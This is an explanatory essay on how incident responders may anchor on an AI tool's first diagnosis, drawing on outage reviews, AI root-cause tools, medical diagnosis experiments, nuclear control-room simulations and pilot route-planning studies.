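# Anchoring of Incident Responders on an AI System's First Diagnosis

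## Incidents, AI diagnoses and the meaning of anchoring

An incident is an unplanned failure or emergency that people must diagnose and stop while it is doing harm. For example, a website may stop taking payments, a power plant may shut down unexpectedly, or a patient's blood pressure may collapse. The responders, such as on-call engineers, control-room operators or emergency clinicians, have always had to guess at a cause from incomplete evidence and then check the guess. AI systems can now make the first guess, sometimes before any person has looked at the data. A correct first diagnosis can save time, but a wrong one can keep responders investigating the wrong cause, because people tend to give early information more weight than it deserves. Psychologists call this tendency anchoring.

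### How an incident runs

*Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (Chan and Cooper, 2020) reconstructs 20 outages from Google's written reviews and interviews with the engineers who responded first. After an automatic alert fired or someone reported a fault, the on-call engineer, who was on duty to answer alerts, triaged the incident by assessing how many users it affected, whether it could spread and who else needed to know. The engineer then investigated by forming a hypothesis about the cause and gathering data to support or refute it, and tried a mitigation, an action to reduce the harm, such as steering traffic away from broken servers. Engineers often repeated triage, investigation and mitigation as new information came in. Permanent repair and the search for the underlying cause typically waited until users were safe, and the responders then wrote a review, or "postmortem".

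All the engineers said they started with graphs of the service's health over time. They typically opened the logs, the detailed records that programs write as they run, only after finding which component had broken. Chan and Cooper sort the underlying causes into six kinds: too little capacity, code changes, configuration changes, a failure in another service, broken infrastructure, and unusual outside traffic. A rising error rate alone is consistent with all six, so a first hypothesis could easily be wrong.

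One engineer can handle a small incident. For larger ones, many companies have adapted the Incident Command System, which firefighters established in 1968 to manage wildfires. In the version that Google's *Incident Response* describes, an incident commander coordinates the work and fills any role nobody else has taken, an operations lead uses tools to try to fix the problem, and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. A proposed cause posted in the shared channel reaches all three, but the commander and the communications lead have little time to examine the data behind it.

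Google advises engineers to stop the harm from an outage before looking for its cause. *Effective Troubleshooting* tells those who want to find the root cause of a major outage first to "Ignore that instinct!" Novice pilots also learn to fly the aeroplane first and then troubleshoot. To stop the harm, a team often needs to know only roughly where the fault is. In one Google outage, customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters, and by 09:56 the responders had traced the failure to a corrupted software image. Google concluded in its review that going back to known good images at that point would have ended the outage by 10:00. The team worked on more specific fixes instead, and errors stopped at 12:11.

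A mitigation can also work while the diagnosis behind it is wrong. In May 2017 a Google engineer noticed that Google Home speakers were fetching voice-recognition data every 30 minutes instead of once a day, and he halted the ongoing software release. A colleague linked the extra traffic to a known bug, so the team raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. The bug caused some of the traffic, but not most of it. Errors came back, a higher limit seemed to fix them, and the release went on to every device. Over a weekend in June, half of users' requests failed. By Google's count, mitigation stopped the impact three times before the team found the main cause. No AI system was involved. The team was misled by an early explanation that was familiar and partly true, and the temporary success of the higher limit probably helped keep the team believing it.

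Acting on a wrong guess can also make an incident worse. Chan and Cooper describe an engineer who suspected a service was running out of quota and pushed a configuration change to add more. Because he misunderstood the tool, the change removed a server and raised the error rate elsewhere.

### What an AI diagnosis tool does

InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering*, a news article from July 2026, distinguishes two designs. In one, a language model works as an agent and chooses which data to fetch. In the other, a fixed pipeline collects and correlates the data, then gives the model a single summary. Agents can pick up signals that nobody planned for, but pipelines are easier to test and debug.

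Atlassian, which makes workplace software, described its pipeline in an August 2026 article for CNCF, a foundation that oversees much open-source infrastructure software. When an incident opens, the pipeline uses a map of which services call each other to narrow the search from hundreds of services to tens. It looks for anomalies separately in metrics (measurements such as error rate), logs, and traces, which record the path of a single request through several services. It then groups anomalies that occurred close together, typically within five minutes either way. Each group's score is the average of exp(−Δt/τ) over all pairs of anomalies, where Δt is the time between the two and τ is a constant that engineers can tune. The value for a pair is 1 if the anomalies are simultaneous and falls toward 0 as the time between them grows.

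The program then follows the map upstream from the worst-affected service. If that service depends on another that showed anomalies earlier, the program treats the earlier one as the more likely origin and scores the path between them. A weighted sum of the two scores ranks the hypotheses and supplies the confidence figure, and a template turns the result into sentences. Atlassian's sample message ends with a confidence of 0.87. That number measures how closely the anomalies line up in time and along the map, and the formula doesn't ensure that 87 in 100 such diagnoses are correct. The program does not yet use software releases as an input, but Atlassian is working on adding them so that the tool can go from identifying "which service is broken" to identifying which change broke it.

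*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and service dependencies in parallel. It attaches the findings to the alert, with links to the source data. Another system adds "a single, credible lead" on the cause, with steps for verifying it, inside the tools the engineer already uses.

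At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the team that runs the internal systems for building and testing code has Claude investigate incidents first. A coordinating agent sends other agents to the various data sources and combines their findings into a message in Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports a median of 14 minutes from the opening of an incident to the first analysis. That is enough time for an engineer to form their own view, while two minutes usually is not. Anthropic sells the tool, so its account is not neutral. Claude starts every investigation by reading a running file of past incidents, so its first hypothesis starts from what has gone wrong recently. This helps when faults recur, but when a new fault only resembles an old one, it could lead to the same mistake the Google Home team made.

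In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe a research tool they built with an unnamed company that runs its software on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across many servers. The tool replies in Slack directly under the alert. The reader first sees a title, a severity and an explanation of the alert, then the proposed root cause and causal explanation, then the evidence, recommended fixes and a confidence label. The list of data sources that the tool could and could not reach comes last and is collapsed by default. Senja and colleagues showed sample messages to six on-call engineers, and all six used the diagnostic part to form their first hypothesis. One warned that showing a cause too early and with too much confidence would "guide the team into the wrong direction".

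Google grades such tools from level 0, where people do everything, to level 4, where software manages the whole incident. At level 1 the software monitors and investigates while a person chooses the action and carries it out. At level 2 the software can also act once a person approves. Anchoring matters at both levels because a person must still choose or approve the action after the diagnosis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that one of Google's agents already works at level 3 for minor incidents, acting without approval.

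### A checkout failure at 02:10

Suppose that an online shop's checkout service starts failing at 02:10. An AI tool gathers the data and posts a first diagnosis that the database has run out of connections (cause B). A database accepts only a limited number of connections at once, and a program that cannot get one has to wait or fail. The evidence for B is good, since the connections have run out. They ran out because a configuration release at 02:00 (cause A) made the client programs leak connections, opening them and never giving them back, which used up the supply in ten minutes. A fault at the outside company that processes card payments (cause C) would also stop checkouts, and at 02:10 nobody has ruled it out.

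B accurately describes the state of the database but is not the root cause. A responder who checks the connections will find what the AI reported and may take that as proof. A responder who acts on B will raise the connection limit or restart the database, and the errors will probably stop until the leak uses up the new connections too. Undoing the 02:00 release ends the incident. Google's troubleshooting advice lists recent changes as a productive place to start, so a well-drilled team might find the release without much theory. A tool with Atlassian's present inputs could at best name the leaking service, because it would have no data on the release. Even with release records, a search that covered only five minutes either side of the alert would begin at 02:05 and miss it.

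Real incidents follow this pattern. In March 2026 a routine deployment at the software company Tracktile applied a connection setting that had suited an older architecture. The services used up the database's connections, and users had slow responses and errors for about an hour and three quarters (Tracktile, *Root Cause Analysis*, 2026). Diagnosis was harder at Clerk, which provides login systems for other companies. Its engineers saw surges in database load seem to disappear and then return. Four days after an automatic database upgrade changed how the database handled connections, they found that it was the cause (Clerk, 2025).

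AI tools sometimes find the cause of an incident and sometimes report only a symptom. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026), the monitoring vendor's AI tool traces a shortage of the company's own database connections to a newly deployed query in 8 minutes, while the engineers take 28. This is a vendor's showcase of a single incident. One of the engineers who spoke to Senja and colleagues described a case in which ARGUS correctly reported that the system could not download a software image, but missed that a clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted it. The tool had no access to that account, and nothing in its message showed that the diagnosis was incomplete.

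Palcuie's 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, comes closest to testimony about the effect on people. Palcuie works on keeping Claude running at Anthropic, and he considers it far better than any human at gathering data. But Claude's servers store partly processed prompts in a cache, and when they lose the cache they have to process those prompts again. Requests and errors then climb together. When Claude is asked to explain the graph, it answers that demand has risen and the team needs more servers. Palcuie had corrected this error six or seven times. He said a newcomer to the team will "immediately be swayed" towards that explanation, though this is one engineer's impression rather than a measurement.

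### Anchoring and the biases around it

Anchoring means giving an early piece of information more influence on later judgement than its evidential value warrants. A first diagnosis is usually some evidence, so responders should give it some weight. If the tool's diagnoses of this type have been right 70% of the time, a responder who at 02:11 thinks B is 70% likely to be the root cause is not anchored. Suppose she then learns that the number of open connections began climbing at 02:00 while traffic stayed flat, and she judges that pattern six times as likely if something other than B is the root cause. The odds on B go from 70:30 to 70:180, so her confidence should fall to 28%, and she is anchored if it falls only to 60%.

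The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave anchoring its name in 1974. In their work, the early information could be an arbitrary number, and people adjusted their estimates away from it too little. A diagnosis differs from an arbitrary number because it names a mechanism and suggests where to look. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning*, a 2011 paper on medical inference, uses "anchoring" for both the influence of an irrelevant starting value and a general undervaluing of information that contradicts a first impression. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review, uses the term only for the diagnostic kind. Its example is a clinician who mistakes a tear in the aorta for a heart attack and then cannot use the conflicting findings to change course. These may be different mental processes that share a name, so an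 effect that researchers measured with arbitrary numbers may not be the same size, or even exist, when a responder fixes on a named cause.

Martínez and Martínez (2026) draw a related distinction in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*. They define anchoring by how people weight early information, and confirmation bias by which evidence people then seek and how they read it once they have a hypothesis in mind. Our responder who stays at 60% is anchored. If she also opens one database dashboard after another and never looks at the release log, that is confirmation bias. They were responding to an experiment in which a patient's own suggestion of a serious illness shifted doctors' diagnoses. The experimenters had not recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand, so the result could not show which process was at work. They argue that a better design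 would vary whether the early cue is meaningful or neutral and whether doctors write down hypotheses before or after it, and would track which tests the doctors order. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A pause or a set of alternatives may be enough against anchoring, whereas confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for contrary evidence. However, this is an opinion paper, and they accept that the two biases often occur together.

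Premature closure is ending the search for a cause before gathering the evidence needed to settle it. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, notes that people generally regard it as a bias in its own right. Al Essa and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, instead treat it as a consequence of physicians' confidence in an early hypothesis. Their view suits incidents better because it makes closure an event that a reviewer can find in the record and keeps it separate from mitigation. A team that raises the connection limit at 02:20 and goes back to bed has closed prematurely, but if it then opens the release log, it has only mitigated. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a small pilot study from 2017, linked anchoring to both slower correct diagnoses and premature closure.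 According to the study, clinicians recover from an anchor by seeking evidence for and against it, but premature closure cuts this process short and confirmation bias distorts it.

Automation bias means relying on what a machine reports, or leaves out, instead of checking for oneself. A colleague who said "it's the database" at 02:11 could anchor the team just as an AI tool could, but only the tool can produce automation bias. The bias is easy to overlook when it comes from an omission. For example, the AI's message does not mention the payment provider, so the responder assumes that somebody or something has checked it. Operators have written little about automation bias. Grafana Labs uses the term, but for AI-written code, which people assume is right because it looks right.

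Nearly all of these definitions come from medicine, and much of the research behind them has doctors or students read written cases. Martínez and Martínez point out that such cases may understate bias because they leave out time pressure, interruptions and fatigue, but that they also leave out the colleagues and fresh examinations that might counter it. Outages differ from both written cases and bedside care because an engineer can often reverse a release within minutes and watch whether the errors stop, so the mitigation also tests the diagnosis. This test can mislead. In the checkout incident, a higher connection limit would also stop the errors for a while.

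## How a first hypothesis narrows an investigation

Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, found that engineers forming a first hypothesis start by looking for a recent software change that matches the trouble. If they find none, they consider anything else they can think of, then follow the cause that comes to mind most easily because the symptoms resemble a recent event or a past one that was hard to diagnose. These shortcuts are sensible when a site is down, but once a responder has a hypothesis, it affects which alternatives come to mind, which evidence she seeks, how she reads ambiguous evidence, and when she stops searching.

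### Four effects in the checkout incident

In a version of the checkout failure without an AI tool, the on-call engineer opens a graph at 02:11, sees that the database has no free connections, and settles on cause B. She then thinks only of versions of B: the limit is too low, a slow query is holding connections open, or customers have arrived in a rush. The 02:00 configuration release (A) and the payment provider (C) do not occur to her. A reviewer can see this in the incident channel, where every candidate cause concerns the database. Similarly, some of the medical students in *Context and clinical reasoning* decided that a patient had strep throat, then dismissed a new skin lesion that should have made them suspect HIV. Earlier work of this kind with more experienced doctors had not found the same pattern.

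Her search for evidence narrows too. She checks the connection count, the query times and the database's memory. The count would be at its limit under either A or B, so checking it three times does not help her choose between them. The narrowing is visible in the list of pages she opened, which includes several database dashboards but neither the release log nor the payment provider's status page.

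When evidence fits several causes, the responder reads it as support for the one she already holds. Suppose payment requests are timing out, which could mean that the provider is down or that the checkout programs are stuck waiting for a database connection. She types "knock-on from the DB" and moves on. That message is a visible sign that she has explained the time-outs without checking them. *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* (Phang, Ravani and colleagues, 2015) reports a related error in an experiment with 55 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Adding typical symptoms of a disease to written cases raised the odds that a resident would diagnose it 2.83-fold, even though those symptoms did not help to distinguish it from the alternatives.

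At 02:20 she raises the connection limit, the errors fall for a while, and she marks the incident as resolved. The sign here is that the incident is closed and its record contains no check that could have distinguished A from B.

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who were more certain of their initial diagnosis listed fewer alternatives, requested less information, saw more support for their diagnosis in the information they received, and changed their minds less often. This is only a correlation, and some physicians may have been certain because they were right.

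### An experiment on premature closure

Researchers usually infer from a wrong answer that someone stopped searching too early. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe this early stopping directly by timing how long people spent reading. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates 12 written cases, which two specialists had prepared from real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had three versions, with a misleading feature at the beginning, the same feature at the end, or no misleading feature. In one case, the patient has cirrhosis of the liver, and the misleading feature is a past operation for prostate cancer, which suggests that the cancer has returned. Each student read four cases in each version and saw no case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared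 on separate screens so the computer could time each part.

| Misleading feature | Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors that matched the misleading feature | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

The misleading feature significantly lowered accuracy whether it came early or late. Accuracy was lowest when it came early, but the difference between the two positions was not statistically significant. Reading time fell significantly, by 11%, only when the feature came early. It fell most, by 16%, for the physical examination, which followed the history. On a rival theory, bias makes two hypotheses compete and should therefore slow people down. The students did not slow down, and Al Essa and colleagues conclude that they accepted the early suggestion and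 put less effort into what followed.

The reading time for the late feature was exactly halfway between the other two, so a late clue may also have some effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. Al Essa and colleagues accept that confirmation bias could also explain faster reading, if students were skimming for supporting evidence. But confirmation bias does not always make people faster. In *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, a simulation study, it was associated with long but narrow consideration of one hypothesis, so a long investigation is not necessarily a broad one.

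The instructions probably enlarged the effect. They told students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, and also told them that "the first impression is often correct". An on-call engineer feels similar time pressure, but usually nobody tells her to trust her first impression.

### Bias, lack of knowledge or sound reasoning

Al Essa and colleagues think that people are susceptible to bias mainly because they lack knowledge. On this view, a doctor who knows which findings separate two similar diseases will notice those findings regardless of what came first. The students had little of this knowledge, since they scored only 0.27 even without a misleading feature.

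Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tested the idea on 91 residents in Brazil. The residents spent up to two hours comparing similar diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, then checked their answers against those of experts. A week later they read a case of one disease and then diagnosed cases of others that resembled it. Residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other group. The study tested availability bias, the tendency to diagnose a disease one has seen recently, so the result may not fully apply to anchoring. Experiments also do not always produce this bias. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that residents made few of the expected errors, perhaps because the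 cases suggested so many diseases that the residents reasoned more carefully. Martínez and Martínez cite reviews that rank premature closure and related biases above lack of knowledge as causes of diagnostic failure.

A rush of customers raises both traffic and connections, while a leak raises only connections. If the checkout engineer knows this, a glance at the traffic graph could lead her to drop the customer-rush theory.

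Norman questions whether the students were biased. To a student, the misleading feature is another clinical finding, and it makes the wrong disease more likely. A program that applied Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, would also shift towards the wrong disease. Norman reports that an AI model of such a calculation did so in the cirrhosis case. The students could have reasoned well and still made more mistakes, because the experimenters had chosen cases in which a strong clue points to the wrong disease.

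This argument accounts for much of the loss of accuracy, but it does not explain why the clue's position mattered, since a Bayesian program would reach the same answer wherever the clue appeared. Norman acknowledges this and replies that the difference between early and late clues was small. The argument also does not explain why the students read faster, unless they had judged that more reading was unlikely to change their answer. Still, Norman is right that a wrong diagnosis after a misleading clue does not prove anchoring, because researchers also need to know how much weight the clue deserved.

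### The triage note and the blood clot

*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) came close to measuring this in real emergencies. The study covered 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients who were short of breath and already had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. This note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits and gave only the symptom in the rest. Heart failure was already in every patient's records, so mentioning it there mainly made it more prominent.

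Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for differences between the patients. Doctors tested 8.8% of patients for an embolism when the note mentioned heart failure, and 13.4% when it did not. The patients they tested waited an average of 90 minutes after arrival for the test, compared with 75. Doctors also ordered more of the blood tests used to detect worsening heart failure, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%. They diagnosed an embolism during the visit in 0.08% of cases, compared with 0.23%. Within 30 days of the visit, however, almost the same share of patients in each group had been diagnosed with an embolism, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Embolisms were apparently about as common in both groups, but doctors found them later when the note mentioned heart failure.

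The patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots, so doctors may have had some reason to test them less. But doctors tested them a third less often, and the statistical uncertainty allows for an embolism rate at most about a fifth lower, so the difference in risk probably does not explain the whole gap in testing. It is harder to rule out that patients who blamed their heart when talking to the nurse did the same with the doctor, who then anchored on their words. Two of the researchers agreed with critics that controlled experiments would help (Ly and Song, 2023, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply*).

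These percentages are based on few patients. About 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure. By the unadjusted rates, doctors found an embolism the same day in about two of them, and would have found about eleven at the rate for other visits. Late diagnosis was also common without such a note: roughly four in five of the embolisms diagnosed within 30 days were found after the emergency visit. Ly and colleagues think that anchoring probably explains little of the overall delay, and they do not know whether it harmed patients. A ticket entitled "database errors at checkout" could influence an engineer as the nurse's note seems to have influenced doctors, but the engineer can check the release log in seconds, while checking for an embolism requires a scan or blood test.

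### Five nuclear crews

In an outage or a plant emergency, several people usually share the diagnosis, and the fault may change while they work. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analysed recordings of five crews of licensed operators who had faced two simulated emergencies in Norway in 2014. In one emergency, a blast damaged the plant's steam generators, where radioactive water from the reactor heats clean water through the walls of thin tubes. A small leak opened at generator 2 after 12 minutes. A tube in generator 3 broke after 20 minutes, and the break grew until minute 40. The crews had to isolate both generators to keep radioactive material out of the atmosphere.

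All five crews formed hypotheses early, although their procedures did not require them to know the cause. Four concluded that only one generator was damaged, which was true for the first eight minutes of the leak. After that, the larger break offered another explanation for the radiation at generator 2, because detectors can pick up radiation from a bigger leak nearby, an effect operators call "shine". Some crews first dismissed the readings at generator 3 as shine, then decided that 3 was broken and dismissed the readings at 2. They changed their minds about which generator had failed but still assumed that only one had.

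Two crews sent a field operator to take samples from generator 2 and never asked for the results. In another crew, two members repeatedly suggested testing it, but their supervisor disagreed and did not act on the advice. A fourth crew discovered the second leak only because the field operator, played by the experimenters, called to report it. The remaining crew spoke of the ruptured "generator or generators", asked for information about generator 2, and made sure it got an answer. It earned the highest average score, 4.7 out of 5.

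The same crew scored only 2.5 in the other emergency, which involved leaks that operators could not isolate. The crew searched actively for the leaks but ran two procedures at once, which added to its workload, and it handled reactor cooling badly. The search probably did not cause the low score, since crews that investigated beyond their procedures reached the procedural goals about as quickly as the others.

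Five crews are too few to estimate how common the behaviour is, and Andersen and colleagues reviewed the recordings looking for confirmation bias. The operators also came from other plants and may have relied on habits suited to those. The procedures mattered too. Every crew made some effort to get samples at first, but all except one gave up after entering the emergency procedures, which did not require a diagnosis. A software team following a rigid runbook (written instructions for handling an alert) could lose interest in the cause in the same way.

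### First guesses in web outages

Accounts of web outages show engineers dropping hypotheses more readily. Allspaw studied an outage at the online marketplace Etsy that began at 1:06 p.m. on 4 December 2014, when a generic homepage replaced the personalised one. Eight engineers took part, and the group discussed five hypotheses, according to the summary *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020). At 1:24 they considered whether a "featured shop" on the page was the cause. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests for one closed shop, which seemed to fit. At 1:36, 12 minutes after first considering the featured shop, they found that a post on the company's blog linked to the closed shop, and they dropped the theory to examine the part of the page that displayed the blog. Each time the engineers voiced a hypothesis, they looked for data that would confirm or refute it.

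*Demystifying the Fight Against Complexity* (Sruthi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found similar habits in 93 published accounts of debugging live cloud systems. The accounts included 159 steps in which engineers rejected a hypothesis and 132 in which they confirmed one. Engineers made just over half of their interventions, such as restarts and configuration changes, while still unsure of the cause. In one case they restarted a service to see whether a delay would disappear, and ruled that service out when the delay persisted. Engineers probably prefer to publish their better investigations, so ordinary on-call work may be less orderly.

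Even in these accounts, wrong early commitments caused harm. One engineer ruled out Amazon's managed Kubernetes service too soon and later regretted "wasting a lot of valuable time". Another blamed a slow storage system on a lock, a mechanism that makes programs take turns, and removed it. The program was actually searching the same machines over and over, and without the lock it overloaded the server. Interventions can also destroy evidence. In 8% of the steps in which engineers gathered extra information, that information had existed during the failure but had since disappeared, often because the system had recovered automatically. In the checkout incident, restarting the client programs would close the leaked connections and remove the best clue to the leak.

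An early guess can also rest on a real fault that is unrelated to the incident. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026) describes an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. Bluesky blamed an outside provider on its status page because an engineer had seen data going missing between a cloud company and Bluesky's data centre. The loss was real, but the outage came from a new internal service that opened far too many connections at once. Hochstein, a reliability engineer, points out that some errors occur even on normal days, so an error noticed during an incident may be unrelated. He also says that responders rightly undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. An early guess can therefore justify a reversible action even when the evidence is too weak to end the search for the cause.

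### Cloudflare's suspected attack

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, changed the permissions on a database. A query then began returning duplicate entries for a file that the company's bot-detection software reads. The file grew beyond the software's limit, and the software failed across the network.

The engineers first suspected an attack that was flooding the network with traffic, for three reasons described in Cloudflare (2025). The company had recently faced a series of very large attacks, which made the hypothesis easy to think of. The hypothesis also fitted the way the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because a program rebuilt the file every five minutes but produced a bad copy only when its query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions.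 Finally, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. This seemed to confirm the hypothesis, because an attacker could have been targeting both systems.

From 11:32 to 13:05 the team investigated high traffic and errors at Workers KV, a Cloudflare storage service, and redirected traffic and limited accounts to help it. At 13:05 they bypassed the failing software for two services, which reduced the harm. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause, and at 14:30 most traffic was flowing again. Cloudflare does not say when the engineers abandoned the attack theory, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay it caused. The engineers may also have lost time because the trouble seemed to start in Workers KV and spread from there, when Workers KV was actually failing because it depended on the broken software. The full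 database in the checkout incident is misleading in the same way.

### Judging a first guess afterwards

The attack theory was a reasonable guess at 11:35, though it looks careless once we know about the file. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured how much knowing the outcome changes such judgements. They asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in four written cases and randomly varied whether each case ended well, ended badly or had no stated ending. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% judged the care adequate after a good outcome and 84% when they did not know the outcome, but only 44% judged the same care adequate after a bad one. Doctors who read the bad ending also put its probability at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those who did not know the outcome. Ratings moved in the same direction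 in two other cases, but not in the fourth, where the care was excellent.

The same problem affects research that finds biases by reviewing failures. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found only 16 articles on bias in critical care. One examined patients who went to an ordinary ward and then needed intensive care within 48 hours, and reported confirmation bias in 55.6% of the 2020 cases. That study would have left out patients whose doctors reasoned the same way but who recovered on the ward. Reviewers also disagree about which biases a case contains (Norman; Martínez and Martínez).

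Reviewers are fairer when they judge each decision by what the responder could see at the time. At 02:11 the checkout engineer had a graph showing exhausted connections, so B was a good first guess. By 02:20 she could have opened the release log but had not, and a reviewer can criticise that without knowing how the incident ended.

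## What happens when the first hypothesis comes from a machine

The checkout engineer who settled on cause B at 02:11 got the idea from a graph. Suppose instead that an AI tool posts the same diagnosis before she opens anything. Her investigation could narrow in the same four ways, from the alternatives she thinks of to the moment she stops looking. It could narrow more if she assumes the tool has already checked everything else, or less if she distrusts it.

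Researchers usually study this by giving people computer advice that the researchers know is wrong. Comparing wrong advice with no advice measures its harm. The gap is usually larger when wrong advice is compared with right advice, because it also includes the help right advice would have given. Two of the medical experiments below make only the second comparison, so their results overstate the harm.

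### Thirty pilots and a poor route

In the early 1990s, Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested a program that helped airline pilots change their route in flight (*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*). The program displayed weather and routes on a map and calculated the time and fuel each route would take. The participants were thirty pilots from eight major airlines, averaging 9,300 flying hours. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the program and about as long working through four cases while thinking aloud.

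Ten pilots used each of three designs. In the drawing design, the pilot drew a route by clicking on the map, and the program filled in the altitudes, fuel and times. In the request design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them. The automatic design had both functions, and at the start of each case it also displayed a suggested route chosen to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

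| Pilots out of ten who: | Drawing design | Request design | Automatic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: worked out routes in more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 2: chose the slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

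Smith and colleagues picked the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the automatic suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it took the plane east between two severe storms that could grow and merge. A western route was better, but four of the ten pilots in the automatic design flew east, compared with one in the drawing design. In the request design, the program offered the eastern route to pilots who asked for no turbulence or rain, and the western route to those who would accept a little of each. Three pilots in this design flew east.

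Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic design worked out routes in more than one direction, which was more than in either of the other groups. Several produced the western route but rejected it solely because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They then appear to have accepted the computer's eastern route by default, without considering that the forecast around it might be wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

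Smith and colleagues therefore consider the label "overreliance" too shallow, since it does not explain what went wrong in the pilots' thinking or what a designer should change. The same thing could happen in the checkout incident. The engineer reads the AI's diagnosis of B, wonders about the payment provider, sees that some payments are still going through, and rules the provider out. She goes back to B without asking what used up the connections. Her notes would show that she had considered an alternative, and a reviewer might conclude that she had kept an open mind.

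The claim that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan rests on four pilots out of ten against one out of ten. If the design had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about three times in ten. The one pilot who flew east in the drawing design made the mistake without any suggestion from the computer. He chose each leg separately, never compared east with west overall, and also said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

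The first case gives firmer evidence that the design changed how pilots thought. A line of thunderstorms lay between Portland and the Chicago area, and every pilot had good routes available to the north. Only two of the ten pilots in the drawing design chose the program's route, while six chose one that stayed further from the storm. The difference between the designs is unlikely to be due to chance. To draw a route, pilots had to decide where to turn back south, and they could then see that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. This led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Almost all the pilots in the other two designs looked at a finished route on the national map and decided it was fine.

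A good suggestion helped in the second case, where two routes around a storm were almost equally long but the northern one had a tailwind. All ten pilots with the automatic design took the northern route, which the program had suggested. Four pilots with the drawing design went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. The fourth case had two defensible routes, and the automatic suggestion had no clear effect.

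*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) covers both the pilots and the dispatchers. It concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. A program is "brittle" if it tends to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. Designers often rely on a person to catch such failures, but these experiments give reason to doubt that the person will.

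Choosing a route is closer to choosing a mitigation than to finding a cause. The pilots also worked alone at a desk and were in no danger. But like an AI diagnosis tool, the program gave a definite answer based on data it treated as complete, while the pilot could see other data that cast doubt on it.

### Diagnosis aids in control rooms

Control-room research is closer to incident response because it has tested aids that propose a cause. In spring 1991, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway gave nuclear operators DISKET, a program that diagnosed faults using rules written by experts. The operators worked in a full simulator of a pressurised-water reactor. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, those who used DISKET diagnosed faults better than those who did not. Their search strategy was "direct and narrowed", while the others searched more broadly and with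 less focus.

A narrow search is efficient if the program has pointed to the right fault, but it would be harmful if the program were wrong. The same change in behaviour could therefore produce the benefit that the Halden researchers measured as well as a harm that they did not measure. The summary of the experiment does not mention any wrong diagnoses.

Later tests leave a similar gap. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) tested 47 participants on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI system that detected abnormal conditions and displayed a procedure for dealing with them, which it updated as the plant changed. Participants with the system performed better and reported less workload. Abbas and colleagues warn that the system could reduce people's awareness of the plant and make them over-reliant, although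 they report that awareness increased in the scenarios they tested.

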